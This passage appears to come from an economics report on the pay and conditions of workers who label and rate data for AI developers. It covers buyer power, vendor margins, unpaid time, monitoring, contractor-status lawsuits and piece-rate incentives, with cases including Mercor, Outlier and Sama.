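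The site and the industry have also changed. Amazon blocked the researchers' program in August 2017, so nobody can simply rerun the observational study. Requesters then posted one rate for everybody, whereas today's vendors hire people onto projects lasting weeks, often at hourly rates that differ by person and skill. If a vendor can guess what each worker would accept, it can raise one worker's pay while keeping the others' low, and the formulas above no longer describe its choice.

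### Estimates from other work

*The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing* (Horton and Chilton, 2010), an earlier study of Mechanical Turk, reached a higher elasticity by estimating the lowest hourly rate that each worker would accept. Workers take the task if their minimum is below the offered rate, so the distribution of minimums gives the whole supply curve. The more workers there are with minimums just above the offer, the higher the elasticity. Dube and colleagues put the result at 0.34 but left it out of their average because it was imputed from a model of behavior. The model assumes that workers respond rationally to the offered wage, and Horton and Chilton acknowledged some evidence that they do not. Even at 0.34, a requester that used its full power to set pay would pay workers only a quarter of the value of their work.

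Duch-Brown, Gomez-Herrera and colleagues (2022), in *Market power and artificial intelligence work on online labour markets*, studied more skilled work on PeoplePerHour, a British site where freelancers bid for projects such as web development. They measured supply by the number of bids a project received and related it to the employer's posted budget. A budget 1 percent higher brought between 0.06 and 0.15 percent more bids, about the same as on Mechanical Turk. The site was hardly concentrated, with an average concentration index of about 120 across its submarkets, based on projects posted in a month. A low index and a very low elasticity can therefore occur in the same market.

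But a bid is only an offer to work, and a freelancer can bid on ten projects in an afternoon. The employer usually needs one person, so an employer who cuts the budget by a quarter and gets 18 bids instead of 19 has learned little about how many hours of work it could buy. Budgets also rise with the size of the job, and the researchers could control for job size only roughly. The estimate is therefore a poor basis for calculating the markdown on a vendor's payroll.

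Two of their other results are more relevant to feedback work. The elasticity was higher for expert-level projects, as one would expect if experts have better alternatives. It also fell by about 0.02 after the site required employers to state the level of experience they wanted, and hence roughly what they would pay. A platform's rules can apparently change its buyers' power even when the number of buyers stays the same.

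Elasticity estimates for conventional jobs are much higher. Duch-Brown and colleagues cite work by Azar, Berry and Marinescu on applications through CareerBuilder, an American job site, that put the elasticity facing a single firm at about 5.8 and found little difference between low-skill and high-skill jobs. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* gives a median of 1.4 for studies that relate employment directly to wages, which implies that workers receive 58 percent of the value they produce. Its corrected estimate puts pay about 12 percent below that value, equivalent to an elasticity of roughly 7.

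Nobody appears to have published a labor supply elasticity for expert feedback work. *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (Herbst, 2026) uses a similar method to answer a different question. The experiment offered online data-entry workers a choice between a randomly set hourly wage and a standard piece rate. Workers who refused the hourly wage could still work for the same buyer by the piece, so their choices show how much they valued steady pay but not how many would have left.

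Advertised rates give indirect evidence of a buyer's power to set pay. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compared platforms' rates for roles open to US residents. For a typical kind of work, the highest-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the lowest-paying one. In law, medicine and finance the gap was 12.5 times, from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. If the jobs were identical and open to the same people, and the labor supply elasticity were 5, a platform whose rival paid 4.35 times as much would attract fewer than one worker for every thousand at the rival. Since the low-paying platforms presumably do find people, either workers are slow to move or the jobs differ a great deal. The jobs certainly differ to some extent, because a category that covers law, medicine and finance includes both surgeons and bookkeepers. Platforms may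 also accept very few applicants for an advertised job.

### Mercor's move from Musen to Nova

Actual pay cuts could supply the missing estimate. On 11 November 2025, Mercor told contractors that it was ending a project called Musen because of "project scope changes", as Ngo (2025) reported in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. The contractors had been analyzing short videos from Instagram and Facebook for $21 an hour. Mercor did not officially name the client, but workers were told it was Meta, according to an account on Dailymotion of Forbes's reporting. Musen had employed about 5,000 people at its peak. Soon after the announcement, Mercor offered workers places on a similar project, Nova, at $16 an hour. The figures come from Business Insider's reporting, which Wilkins summarizes in *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage*.

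Mercor said Nova offered steadier work and higher limits on weekly hours. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said the company had made clear from the start that Musen was temporary, while its head of communications called the contractors' claims "inaccurate" and declined to elaborate, Ngo reported. A contractor who moved to Nova said the tasks were nearly identical.

If nothing but pay had changed, the share of workers who stayed would be (16/21) raised to the power *e*. Out of 5,000 workers, the number who stayed would vary widely with *e*.

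| *e* | Workers who stay | Share lost | Share of value paid if the buyer uses its full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 4,870 | 3% | 9% |
| 1.4 | about 3,420 | 32% | 58% |
| 5 | about 1,280 | 74% | 83% |

The public reports don't include how many people received or accepted an offer, so they can't show which row is closest. One worker quoted by Wilkins said that colleagues had wanted to boycott Nova but could not afford to. This is consistent with a low elasticity, but reporters were more likely to hear from people who stayed in touch with the project than from those who had found something better.

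The cut alone is also compatible with a competitive market. If many other people would label videos for $16, that may be the going rate, and Musen may have paid above it. The work may also have become less valuable to the client, which would lower pay under any market structure. A buyer that faced an elasticity of 5 could still make the cut if it now needed only a quarter of the people. If Meta paid Mercor the same price for both projects, the $5 went to Mercor's margin, but if Meta negotiated a lower price, the power to set pay may have been Meta's. Distinguishing between these last two cases requires the contract prices.

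Hours changed as well as pay. Contractors said that in its last weeks Musen had sometimes paused and that promised hours had been cut. Someone who worked 20 hours a week at $21 earned $420, and would need a little over 26 hours at $16 to earn the same. If Nova really provided those hours, a worker might accept it to maintain their weekly income, so acceptance would not show indifference to the hourly rate.

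Mercor's own records could narrow the range considerably. If 97 percent of the people offered Nova accepted at $16, the elasticity could not exceed ln(1/0.97)/ln(21/16), or about 0.11, because at most 100 percent could have accepted at $21. This assumes that the two projects were otherwise alike. An acceptance rate of 50 percent would put the ceiling at about 2.5. A rate of 20 percent would leave it near 6, which would not show whether the elasticity was high or low, because many people might have refused at $21 too.

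Random offers would remove that ambiguity. Equitable Growth's *Wage and employment implications of U.S. labor market monopsony* describes varying wages experimentally and observing turnover as the cleanest test of monopsony power. A vendor could offer a new project to some workers at $16 and others at $21, with the same tasks and weekly hours, without showing either group the other's rate. If 80 percent accepted at $21, then about 78 percent would accept at $16 when *e* is 0.1, and about 21 percent when it is 5. A hundred people in each group would be plenty to distinguish these two values of *e*, but distinguishing 0.1 from 0.5 would take about four hundred in each.

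The vendor would then need to record both acceptances and hours worked for several months. Workers who accept the lower rate may work fewer hours or leave once they find another project, and a one-week test would miss both. Payment records from competing vendors would show whether those who refused found similar work elsewhere. The same experiment could also test whether lower pay worsens the labels.

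### Reported cuts at Outlier

Scale AI's platform for feedback workers, Outlier, has drawn similar complaints, but the evidence is thinner. *Flexible, but not transparent* (2024), an anonymous technical writer's Glassdoor review, describes a starting rate of $35 an hour that was cut three times, to $20, without a reasonable explanation. During the same period, the writer was praised and promoted to more responsible work. The newsletter Breaking Even This Week, which relays a December 2025 investigation, reports that effective pay on Outlier fell from about $50 an hour to about $20. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, describes lower pay for overtime.

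A buyer that cut pay from $35 to $20 would lose about 5 percent of its workers if *e* were 0.1 and 94 percent if *e* were 5. An employer that expected to lose anywhere near 94 percent would be unlikely to make such a cut to people it wanted to keep. The reviewer evidently kept working after the earlier cuts, which suggests a low elasticity, but we can't tell from one person's history how many others left. Scale had also lost major customers by the time of the later report, so it may have needed less labor.

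Lower overtime pay fits the two-elasticity formula fairly well. A buyer that uses its full power pays less for whichever of workers' decisions responds less to pay, and people who are already working may be easier to keep than newcomers are to attract. But the lower rate could equally be a way to discourage long shifts.

The fall from $50 to $20 is the largest of these figures and the hardest to interpret, because it refers to effective rates. An effective rate can fall because the posted rate drops or because workers spend more unpaid time on training or waiting for tasks. To estimate an elasticity from the Outlier cuts, a researcher would need to know how much of the fall came from lower posted rates and how much from unpaid time.

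## How to work out what feedback workers earn after fees and unpaid time

Public figures for feedback pay often describe different things. Some are what a developer pays a vendor, some are what the vendor advertises, and a few are what a worker has left at the end of the week. Two calculations help to keep them apart. One is the share of the developer's payment that reaches the worker:

worker's share = worker's hourly pay / developer's payment for that hour.

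The other is effective hourly pay:

effective hourly pay = earnings after fees / (paid hours + unpaid hours).

Unpaid hours include waiting for tasks, training, qualification tests and work that the buyer rejects. Fees are the amounts that a platform or payment service deducts. If a developer pays a vendor $40 for an hour of rating and the vendor pays the worker $20, the worker's share is 50 percent. If the worker also spends 15 unpaid minutes looking for tasks for every paid hour, effective pay is $16 an hour. A vendor can increase the worker's share while reducing effective pay, for instance by raising the hourly rate it pays workers but no longer paying for training.

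### Markdowns along the chain

Several firms may take a cut before the worker is paid. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that supplies raters to Google, employs some raters directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. This arrangement may force the staffing firms to bid against one another on labor costs.

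When each firm in a chain has buyer power, the markdowns multiply. A firm that faces an elasticity of 4 pays 80 percent of what an hour is worth to it, by the formula given earlier. If the developer, vendor and subcontractor each face that elasticity and an hour of rating is worth $50 to the developer, the vendor gets $40, the subcontractor $32 and the worker $25.60. The worker's share is 51 percent of the hour's value to the developer (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

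This version leaves out the firms' other costs. A vendor has to recruit and test people, check their work and redo some of it. An hour of labor is therefore worth less to the vendor than the price it charges, and the vendor's markdown applies only to what remains after these costs. The right-hand column below assumes these costs are $8 an hour for the vendor and $3 for the subcontractor.

| | No other costs | With other costs |
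|---|---|---|
| Value of the hour to the developer | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| Developer pays vendor | $40.00 | $40.00 |
| Vendor pays subcontractor | $32.00 | $25.60 |
| Subcontractor pays worker | $25.60 | $18.08 |
| Worker's share of developer's payment | 64% | 45% |

In the right-hand column, $21.92 of the developer's $40 goes to someone other than the worker. Half of that, $11, covers real costs, and the other half comes from the two firms' power over pay. If the firms had the same costs but no such power, the worker would get $29, or 73 percent. An analyst who knows only the $40 and the $18.08 cannot separate costs from the effect of that power, so a vendor's margin does not measure the markdown in pay.

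A vendor's margin can also understate what the worker loses. If the developer pays half of what the work is worth and the vendor keeps 10 percent, the margin is small, but the worker gets less than half of the work's value.

Costs that don't change with the hours worked, such as an office lease, don't reduce what one more hour of labor is worth to the vendor, so they don't belong in the markdown. But the vendor must still recover them from the gap between its price and its payroll, so it can have some gap and still earn only ordinary profits.

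### OpenAI's contract with Sama

What a client pays for feedback work and what the workers earn are rarely both public. Perrigo (2023) could compare them in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for TIME, because he had seen workers' payslips and internal documents from OpenAI and Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm. In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total. About three dozen Sama workers in Kenya labeled passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech or violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector of such material, which it later built into ChatGPT.

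OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. The junior labelers who made up most of the teams took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax, or 11 to 12 percent of that rate. The analysts who checked their work could take home up to $2, or 16 percent. Sama replied that workers could earn from $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, which would be 12 to 30 percent, but declined to say which jobs paid near the top of that range. It added that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders.

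Sama's objection is right in principle, but the analysts' wages explain little of the gap. If one analyst on $2 an hour checked the work of four labelers, that would add 50 cents to the cost of each hour of labeling. Taxes and benefits would also add to the cost, because take-home pay is less than what Sama spent on a worker. But costs would have to come to about $11 per hour of labeling to explain the whole gap. If they came to $6, a labeler on $1.44 would have received about 22 percent of what remained after costs. A firm that used its full power over pay would choose that share if it faced a labor supply elasticity of roughly 0.3.

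The gap may also have come from Sama's power as a seller. If few firms were ready to take on this kind of material, OpenAI would have paid well above cost, whatever labelers earned. Wages elsewhere in Nairobi were also low. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the legal minimum for a receptionist in the city was $1.52 an hour. Sama could probably have filled these jobs at similar pay even if many other employers had competed for the same workers.

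Three employees said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. At 250 a shift, a worker had just over two minutes for each passage and earned about 5 cents of the 45 cents OpenAI paid for it. At 70, the worker had almost eight minutes and earned about 17 cents of the $1.61 OpenAI paid.

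OpenAI told Perrigo that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. A developer that hires workers through a vendor can say this truthfully and still influence their pay and support, because the price it agrees to limits what the vendor can spend.

The work ended in early 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. Sama had begun a separate pilot to collect violent and sexual images for OpenAI, and said it withdrew because OpenAI's additional instructions referred to illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such content. Four employees recalled their managers saying instead that Sama was reacting to a TIME article about its moderation work for Facebook. Most of the team moved to lower-paid projects, and others lost their jobs. In January 2023 Sama announced it would stop all content moderation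 and language work.

### Mercor's margins

Mercor's contractors receive a much larger share, about two thirds of the company's revenue according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. That would be about $410 million for the first half of 2026.

The comparison with Sama makes Mercor look somewhat better than it should. The Kenyan figures are after tax, and Sama employed its workers and provided offices and benefits. Mercor's contractors generally pay for their own equipment and insurance, and in the United States they pay the employer's share of payroll tax as well as their own. But these differences are too small to bring the workers' share down from two thirds to anywhere near 12 percent. Expert labor is also expensive, so recruiting and checking take up a smaller part of the price. If those costs are $10 an hour,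 they take up most of a $12.50 rate but only a tenth of a $100 one.

Mercor's gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27 percent in 2025 and 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The company forecasts 46 percent for 2027 and 56 percent for 2030. If contractor pay made up all the direct costs, contractors would receive these amounts from each $100 that a customer spends:

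| Period | Gross margin | Paid to contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 27% | $73 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 33% | $67 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 46% | $54 |
| 2030 (forecast) | 56% | $44 |

Contractors' share can fall without their pay falling. A contractor who earns $67 an hour today would still earn $67 in 2030 if the customer's price rose from $100 to about $152. Mercor could also reach its forecast by selling different products. In July 2026 it announced the purchase of Deeptune, which designs simulated software environments where models practice tasks. Such environments may need less contractor time for each dollar of sales. Mercor attributes the forecast to growth and a changing mix of business, and it expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

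Mercor's margin rose to 33 percent even though nearly all of its revenue comes from model developers. This is some evidence against the view that a few developers dictate prices to their vendors, since developers with great power over Mercor would be expected to push its margin down. However, Mercor could have recovered the difference from its contractors. Choosing between these explanations would require the price per hour that developers paid and the contractor's rate for the same kind of project in both years.

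### Counting the unpaid hours

Research on Mechanical Turk did much to establish the practice of counting unpaid time in wage estimates. In 2018 Kotaro Hara and co-authors published an analysis of 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers on the site. They found a median wage of about $2 an hour, with only 4 percent of workers earning more than $7.25, the federal minimum wage. The result depended on how the researchers treated the time workers spent searching for tasks, doing work that requesters rejected and starting tasks they never submitted. According to UCLA Anderson Review, legislators later cited a median of $1.77 for the site in a letter about data workers. These figures date from the mid-2010s.

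Newer research still finds a lot of unpaid time. In a 2022 study quoted by AlgorithmWatch, platform workers in the Global South worked an average of 22.7 hours a week, 7.8 of them unpaid. With about 34 percent of their time unpaid, a rate of $10 per paid hour came to roughly $6.50 per hour worked.

The most detailed recent source for the United States is a survey by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and TechEquity, an advocacy organization. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. They included search raters and content writers as well as people who evaluate language models.

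The organizers tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and shared it through worker networks. People with a complaint were probably more likely to answer, and the union is campaigning for better conditions at some of these vendors. The percentages therefore describe the respondents, not American data workers in general. Some of the percentages also conflict; for example, the share of independent contractors is 19 percent in one place and 23 percent in another.

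The median wage was $15 an hour, based on 137 answers, and the median paid week was 29 hours. AWU-CWA and TechEquity multiply these to get annual earnings of $22,620, which assumes 52 weeks of work and is not the median of respondents' actual annual earnings. Part-time employees had a median wage of $14.60, compared with about $21 for both full-time employees and contractors.

Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said that their employer paid for such time. A worker with the median wage and hours earns $435 a week. Eight unpaid hours raise the working week from 29 hours to 37, so effective pay is

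$435 / 37 = $11.76.

With three unpaid hours, the effective rate is $13.59. The lower figure isn't typical of the sample, because most respondents waited eight hours or less, and some of those who waited longer may have been paid for it. A small amount of unpaid time can still matter when pay is close to a legal minimum. One Telus rater in Missouri earned $14 an hour when the state minimum was $13.75. In a 29-hour week, a little over half an hour of unpaid work would bring the effective rate below that minimum.

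A parent who can listen for a task alert while looking after a child gives up less by waiting than someone who must keep refreshing a screen. It therefore makes sense to calculate effective pay twice, once counting all the waiting and once counting only the waiting during which the worker could do nothing else.

Tests and training also take unpaid time. In the survey, 53 percent of respondents said they received nothing for qualification tests, and 26 percent said they received nothing for training. Among contractors, 56 percent said their training was unpaid. Some people pass a test and never get a task, so they earn nothing for those hours. A vendor that calculates average pay from its active workers will leave these people out.

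Time limits can reduce hourly earnings just as a lower rate would. Of the 69 percent of respondents whose jobs set an average time per task, more than half thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker said they could claim only five minutes for reviewing a video, however long it took. At $14 an hour, a worker who spends ten minutes on the review earns $7 an hour for that task. Workers who rush to stay within the limit may give Google less accurate ratings.

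Poor training makes tasks take longer. Only 15 percent of respondents called their training highly effective, and 46 percent said that at least several times a week they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Workers who have to look up the rules halfway through a task often do it unpaid, because the paid time covers only the rating itself.

### Whether experts escape buyer power

In October 2026 recruiters were advertising hourly rates of $400 for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The attorneys' rate is almost 27 times the median wage in the union's survey.

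Buyers can have power even when pay is high. If a firm uses its full power and faces a labor supply elasticity of 4, it pays $400 for an hour worth $500 to it. With an elasticity of 1, the hour would be worth $800. If the attorney's vendor kept a third of what the developer pays, as Mercor does on average, the developer would be paying about $600. None of these values is public, so the rate alone is weak evidence of the markdown's size.

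The better reason to think that experts face less buyer power is that many can easily earn money elsewhere. An attorney with paying clients can ignore a poor offer, and a vendor that needs civil rights lawyers this month has few candidates. The higher elasticity for expert projects on PeoplePerHour is consistent with this.

A degree protects workers much less when they have few other offers. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that recruiters had wanted experts in particular areas of biology, but that people without advanced degrees ended up doing the same work. The worker thought companies were taking advantage of people whose degrees had little value in the job market. Buyers' power over an expert's pay depends on the expert's current options, so it can grow if an attorney gives up a practice to grade answers full time.

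An advertised rate also applies only to the hours a vendor provides. An attorney who spends five unpaid hours on applications, tests and training and then gets five hours of work at $400 an hour has earned $200 an hour. This is still excellent pay, but the attorney has lost a larger share of the advertised rate than the rater who waits eight hours a week. Scarce experts probably escape much of the pressure on rates but less of the pressure on conditions, because vendors tend to set the same conditions for everyone on a project.

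### Conditions that act like lower pay

#### Sudden endings

Unpaid preparation lowers effective hourly pay more when a project ends early. Suppose a job pays $50 an hour and requires six unpaid hours of tests and training. If it lasts 60 paid hours, effective pay is about $45 an hour. If it stops after 10, effective pay is about $31. Workers cannot know in advance how long a project will last. Mercor replaced Musen with the lower-paid Nova without much warning, and the Sama workers learned at a meeting that their contracts for OpenAI were over.

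Suspensions do similar damage to individual workers. In the union's survey, 31 percent of respondents said a vendor had suspended them, and 88 percent of those were not paid during the suspension. One Outlier worker was locked out for three months and got back in only after a manager intervened. The worker concluded that an automated flag had caused the lockout.

#### Monitoring

Monitoring makes the same work less attractive and creates a risk of losing pay. Scale's screen-monitoring notice for Outlier, dated August 2026, covers projects on which software captures the worker's screen about once a minute. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that workers may refuse, but then cannot start or continue paid sessions on those projects. Scale can withhold payment or suspend an account because of automated detections, in severe cases after a single capture.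 If mistaken detections cost workers 2 percent of their total earnings, average pay falls by 2 percent, but a few workers bear nearly all of the loss.

Other forms of tracking are in dispute. On 27 October 2026 privacy campaigners filed five complaints against Scale under European data protection law, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). The campaigners allege that outside companies' trackers follow Outlier workers, that the platform demands repeated identity checks and that some workers got no answer when they asked for their data. In the French complaint, they allege that one tracker logged cursor movements and typing.

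Scale told Reuters that the allegations were "unfounded and inaccurate", according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The company said it discloses its practices, requires consent, and uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

Vendors face fraud, so even a competitive market would probably have some monitoring. But in such a market, a vendor would have to pay more for monitored work if workers disliked being monitored. Outlier has both monitored and unmonitored projects, so Scale could check whether similar tasks pay more when it records the screen. If the pay is the same and workers accept the recorded tasks just as readily, either they don't mind being recorded or they have few alternatives.

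#### Disturbing material

Economists expect unpleasant work to pay more than pleasant work that needs the same skills. Sama paid its junior labelers about $70 a month extra for handling explicit content, on top of a basic salary of $170. Over 20 shifts of nine hours each, the bonus came to about 39 cents an hour.

All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions of a passage he had read. They described counseling sessions as rare and unhelpful because of pressure to be productive, and two said they could attend only in groups. Sama disputed this and said licensed therapists were available individually at any time. Four interviews are too few to establish how common such harm was among three dozen workers, but they give reason to doubt that the 39-cent premium compensated for it. Some workers still wanted to continue because the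 money supported their families, so a worker's acceptance of the premium is weak evidence that it was adequate.

American workers report similar pressures. Seventy percent of the union's respondents said an employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or change projects, but 11 percent said they would lose their job if they refused. A Telus worker who had seen videos of people dying feared that opting out would leave them with no tasks. Sixty-two percent of respondents had no mental health support from their employer, and only 1 percent had a limit on their time with such material.

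Red-teamers can also face a financial risk. A former Outlier worker described tasks that allowed two hours to make a model misbehave and paid nothing if the attempt failed. If a worker succeeds seven times out of ten at a nominal $30 an hour, effective pay is $21, and it falls further as models become harder to break. This strain may also bias labels, but the harm to workers matters even if it doesn't.

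### Lawsuits over contractor status

Much of this unpaid time depends on whether the law treats feedback workers as employees. An employee in California has rights to the minimum wage, overtime, rest breaks and repayment of business expenses, while an independent contractor generally does not. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and runs an independent business doing that kind of work. A vendor that sells labeled data would struggle to argue that labeling is outside its usual business.

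Steve McKinney, a former worker, sued Scale on this basis in December 2024. He alleged that Scale periodically took screenshots of workers' computers, cut their pay when tasks ran longer than it had estimated and moved them to lower-paid projects without notice. Clarkson Law Firm, which represents workers against Scale, has also alleged that the company demanded unpaid training. Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and a San Francisco court has given the settlement preliminary approval, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. If 20,000 people qualified, each would receive $625 before lawyers' fees. No court decided whether the workers were employees, so that question remains open.

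King and Siegel, a firm that represents employees, takes the payment as a sign that Scale would have struggled to pass California's test, though companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial. Federal enforcement has been weaker. Gazetteer SF reported that the US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale in May 2025, on the same day that another former worker sued for unpaid wages.

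In a similar case in Texas, a worker filed a proposed class action against Mercor over contractor status in May 2026, and the following month Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Arbitration agreements often require workers to bring their claims individually. Someone who worked eight unpaid hours a week for 20 weeks at $15 an hour would have a claim of $2,400, which few lawyers would take on.

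## How to choose between piece rates, hourly pay and bonuses

A vendor can pay feedback workers for each label, for each hour or for labels that pass a check. Two of these schemes can cost the same per hour but give workers very different incentives to take care. An analyst studying whether low pay worsens labels therefore has to separate the amount of pay from the way it is calculated.

### What a piece rate does to care

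In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled jobs in which an employer can measure only part of the work. In labeling, the employer can count labels but cannot easily see how much care went into them. Workers have limited effort to divide between speed and care, so a higher rate per label shifts effort toward speed. An employer that can't measure care at all may do best to pay a fixed wage and rely on the care people take when they have no reason to hurry. This conclusion depends on people taking some care for its own sake, and on speed and care competing for the same effort.

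Suppose a preference label pays 50 cents. A careful worker takes four minutes to read two long answers and check some facts, while a careless worker takes one minute. The careful worker earns $7.50 an hour for 15 labels, and the careless worker earns $30 an hour for 60.

The buyer can audit some of the labels. If it audits 5 percent and recognizes every careless one, it catches a careless worker three times an hour. Rushing brings in an extra $22.50 an hour, so each catch must cost the worker $7.50 to remove the temptation. In general,

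required loss per catch = pay per label × (1 − careful speed / careless speed) / share audited.

The required loss here is $0.50 × 0.75 / 0.05, or $7.50. Refusing to pay for the bad label costs the worker 50 cents, a fifteenth of that amount, and would be enough only if the buyer audited 75 percent of the labels. A higher piece rate doesn't solve the problem, because at $1 a label both the gain from rushing and the required loss double.

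Audits of preference labels catch less than this, because a worker who picks at random between two answers is right half the time. The required loss in the example therefore rises to $15. Careful workers also disagree with auditors. If they do so on a quarter of audited labels, the required loss is about $17, and a careful worker loses about $3.20 of each hour's $7.50 through honest disagreement. A buyer that imposed this penalty without raising the rate would drive careful workers away.

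Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but it lets workers dawdle. Vendors therefore add targets and time limits, which can make hourly pay work like a piece rate. For example, the Telus worker with the five-minute limit was in practice paid a fixed amount per video, despite the hourly wage.

### What a worker has to lose

Vendors can also punish carelessness by no longer offering tasks. The worker then loses the job, and that loss is only as large as the job's advantage over the next best one. An efficiency wage is pay above that alternative, which an employer offers so that workers will take care to keep the job. Suppose a project has 200 hours left and each careless hour brings a 1 percent chance of dismissal. The expected loss from one careless hour is then roughly

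0.01 × 200 × (pay − next best pay).

| Pay on the project | Next best pay | Cost of losing the project | Expected loss per careless hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $15 | $1,000 | $10 |
| $16 | $15 | $200 | $2 |
| $16 | $11 | $1,000 | $10 |

If being careless saves a worker effort they value at $3 an hour, they will take care when the expected loss from carelessness is $10 an hour but not when it is $2.

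Buyer power can weaken or strengthen a worker's motive to take care. A buyer that cuts hourly pay from $20 to $16 makes the job less worth keeping. But buyers often have power because workers' alternatives are poor. A worker who earns $16 and could get only $11 elsewhere would lose $5 an hour if dismissed, as much as a worker who earns $20 and could get $15. The threat of dismissal also depends on how much work remains. The worker on $20 risks losing $1,000 with 200 hours left, but only $200 with 40 hours left. A vendor that ends projects without warning, as Mercor did with Musen, can therefore weaken the motive to take care as much as a large pay cut would.

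Workers may also respond to whether the pay seems fair. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, describe the fair wage-effort hypothesis, under which people put in less than their normal effort when they are paid less than they consider fair. If that is right, a buyer that pays badly may get less effort even from workers who cannot afford to leave.

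### Who takes the work and who stays

Pay also affects label quality by changing who does the work, so labels can get worse even if nobody changes how they work. Andersen and Lau (2018) point out in *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* that different rates may attract different people. At 50 cents a label, a careful person who labels 15 items an hour earns $7.50 and has no reason to accept that if another job pays $12, while a careless one who labels 60 earns $30 and stays.

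Low pay by itself may not drive out the better workers, because those with the best alternatives leave first, and they aren't always the best graders. A pay cut hardly changes the workforce when few workers respond to pay, as in the Mechanical Turk experiments of Dube and colleagues. This inelastic supply gives a buyer its power, but it also limits how many good graders a pay cut drives away, at least in the short run.

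When pay is low, more people leave over a period of months, and their replacements have to learn the task. Workers may also quit partway through. In *How to Minimize Dropout Rate on Mechanical Turk*, Leib Litman examined 30 studies on the site and found that workers on low rates were more likely to quit before finishing and spent less time on each question. The studies presumably differed in more than pay, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it suggests that a buyer who looks only at completed work will miss part of the effect of pay.

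### Whether higher pay buys better work

Economists have been puzzled that higher pay on Mechanical Turk did not seem to improve the work. The puzzle comes largely from two experiments that Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published in 2009. Workers received a set reward for each task and could do as many as they liked. Larger rewards led them to do more tasks but not to do them better. When asked afterwards what a fair reward would have been, workers always named somewhat more than they had received, and those who had been paid more named higher amounts. They seem to have judged fairness by the rate they were offered.

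In word puzzles, a quota that paid only for completed puzzles produced better work for less money than a piece rate for each word found. Workers on a piece rate can find the easy words and move on, while workers on a quota must also find the hardest ones to get paid.

Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig (2015) reached a similar result on the level of pay in *The Relationship Between Motivation, Monetary Compensation, and Data Quality*, a study of workers in the United States and India. According to Litman's summary, they replicated in both countries an earlier finding that paying a dollar instead of 5 cents for a survey made no difference to its internal reliability, which is how well a person's answers to related questions fit together. This is an undemanding measure, since someone can answer consistently without thinking hard.

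Medical Xpress' *Rationalizations by low-paid microworkers raise questions of ethics, rigor* (2018) describes a Penn State study in which lower-paid Mechanical Turk workers were more likely to reduce their effort. They also overestimated the importance of their work, perhaps to rationalize accepting the rate.

Robertson and Yoon (2019), in *You Get What You Pay For*, gave the same ten questions to four groups of 250 workers. Four questions required mathematics and six required careful reading.

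| Pay | Correct answers, compared with the lowest-paid group | Mathematics (of 4) | Careful reading (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | (5.2 of 10) | | |
| $0.25 plus $0.10 per correct answer | +0.58 | +0.39 | +0.18 |
| $1.50 | +0.75 | +0.17 | +0.59 |
| $1.25 plus $0.10 per correct answer | +1.05 | +0.42 | +0.63 |

Bonuses improved performance on mathematics, and higher base pay improved performance on reading. The other effects (0.18 for the bonus on reading and 0.17 for base pay on mathematics) were small enough to be due to chance. Including Amazon's fees, a correct answer cost 18 cents in the cheaper bonus group and 35 cents in the group on a flat $1.50, so base pay was the more expensive way to improve the work overall. Robertson and Yoon suggest that workers took a high base rate as a sign of strict standards or of further well-paid work. Either explanation would fit the efficiency-wage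 account.

The four offers went up on different days, and workers were not assigned to them at random, so the groups may have differed. The first group, which was paid the least, had more people with advanced degrees. That should have improved its work and made the effect of pay look smaller.

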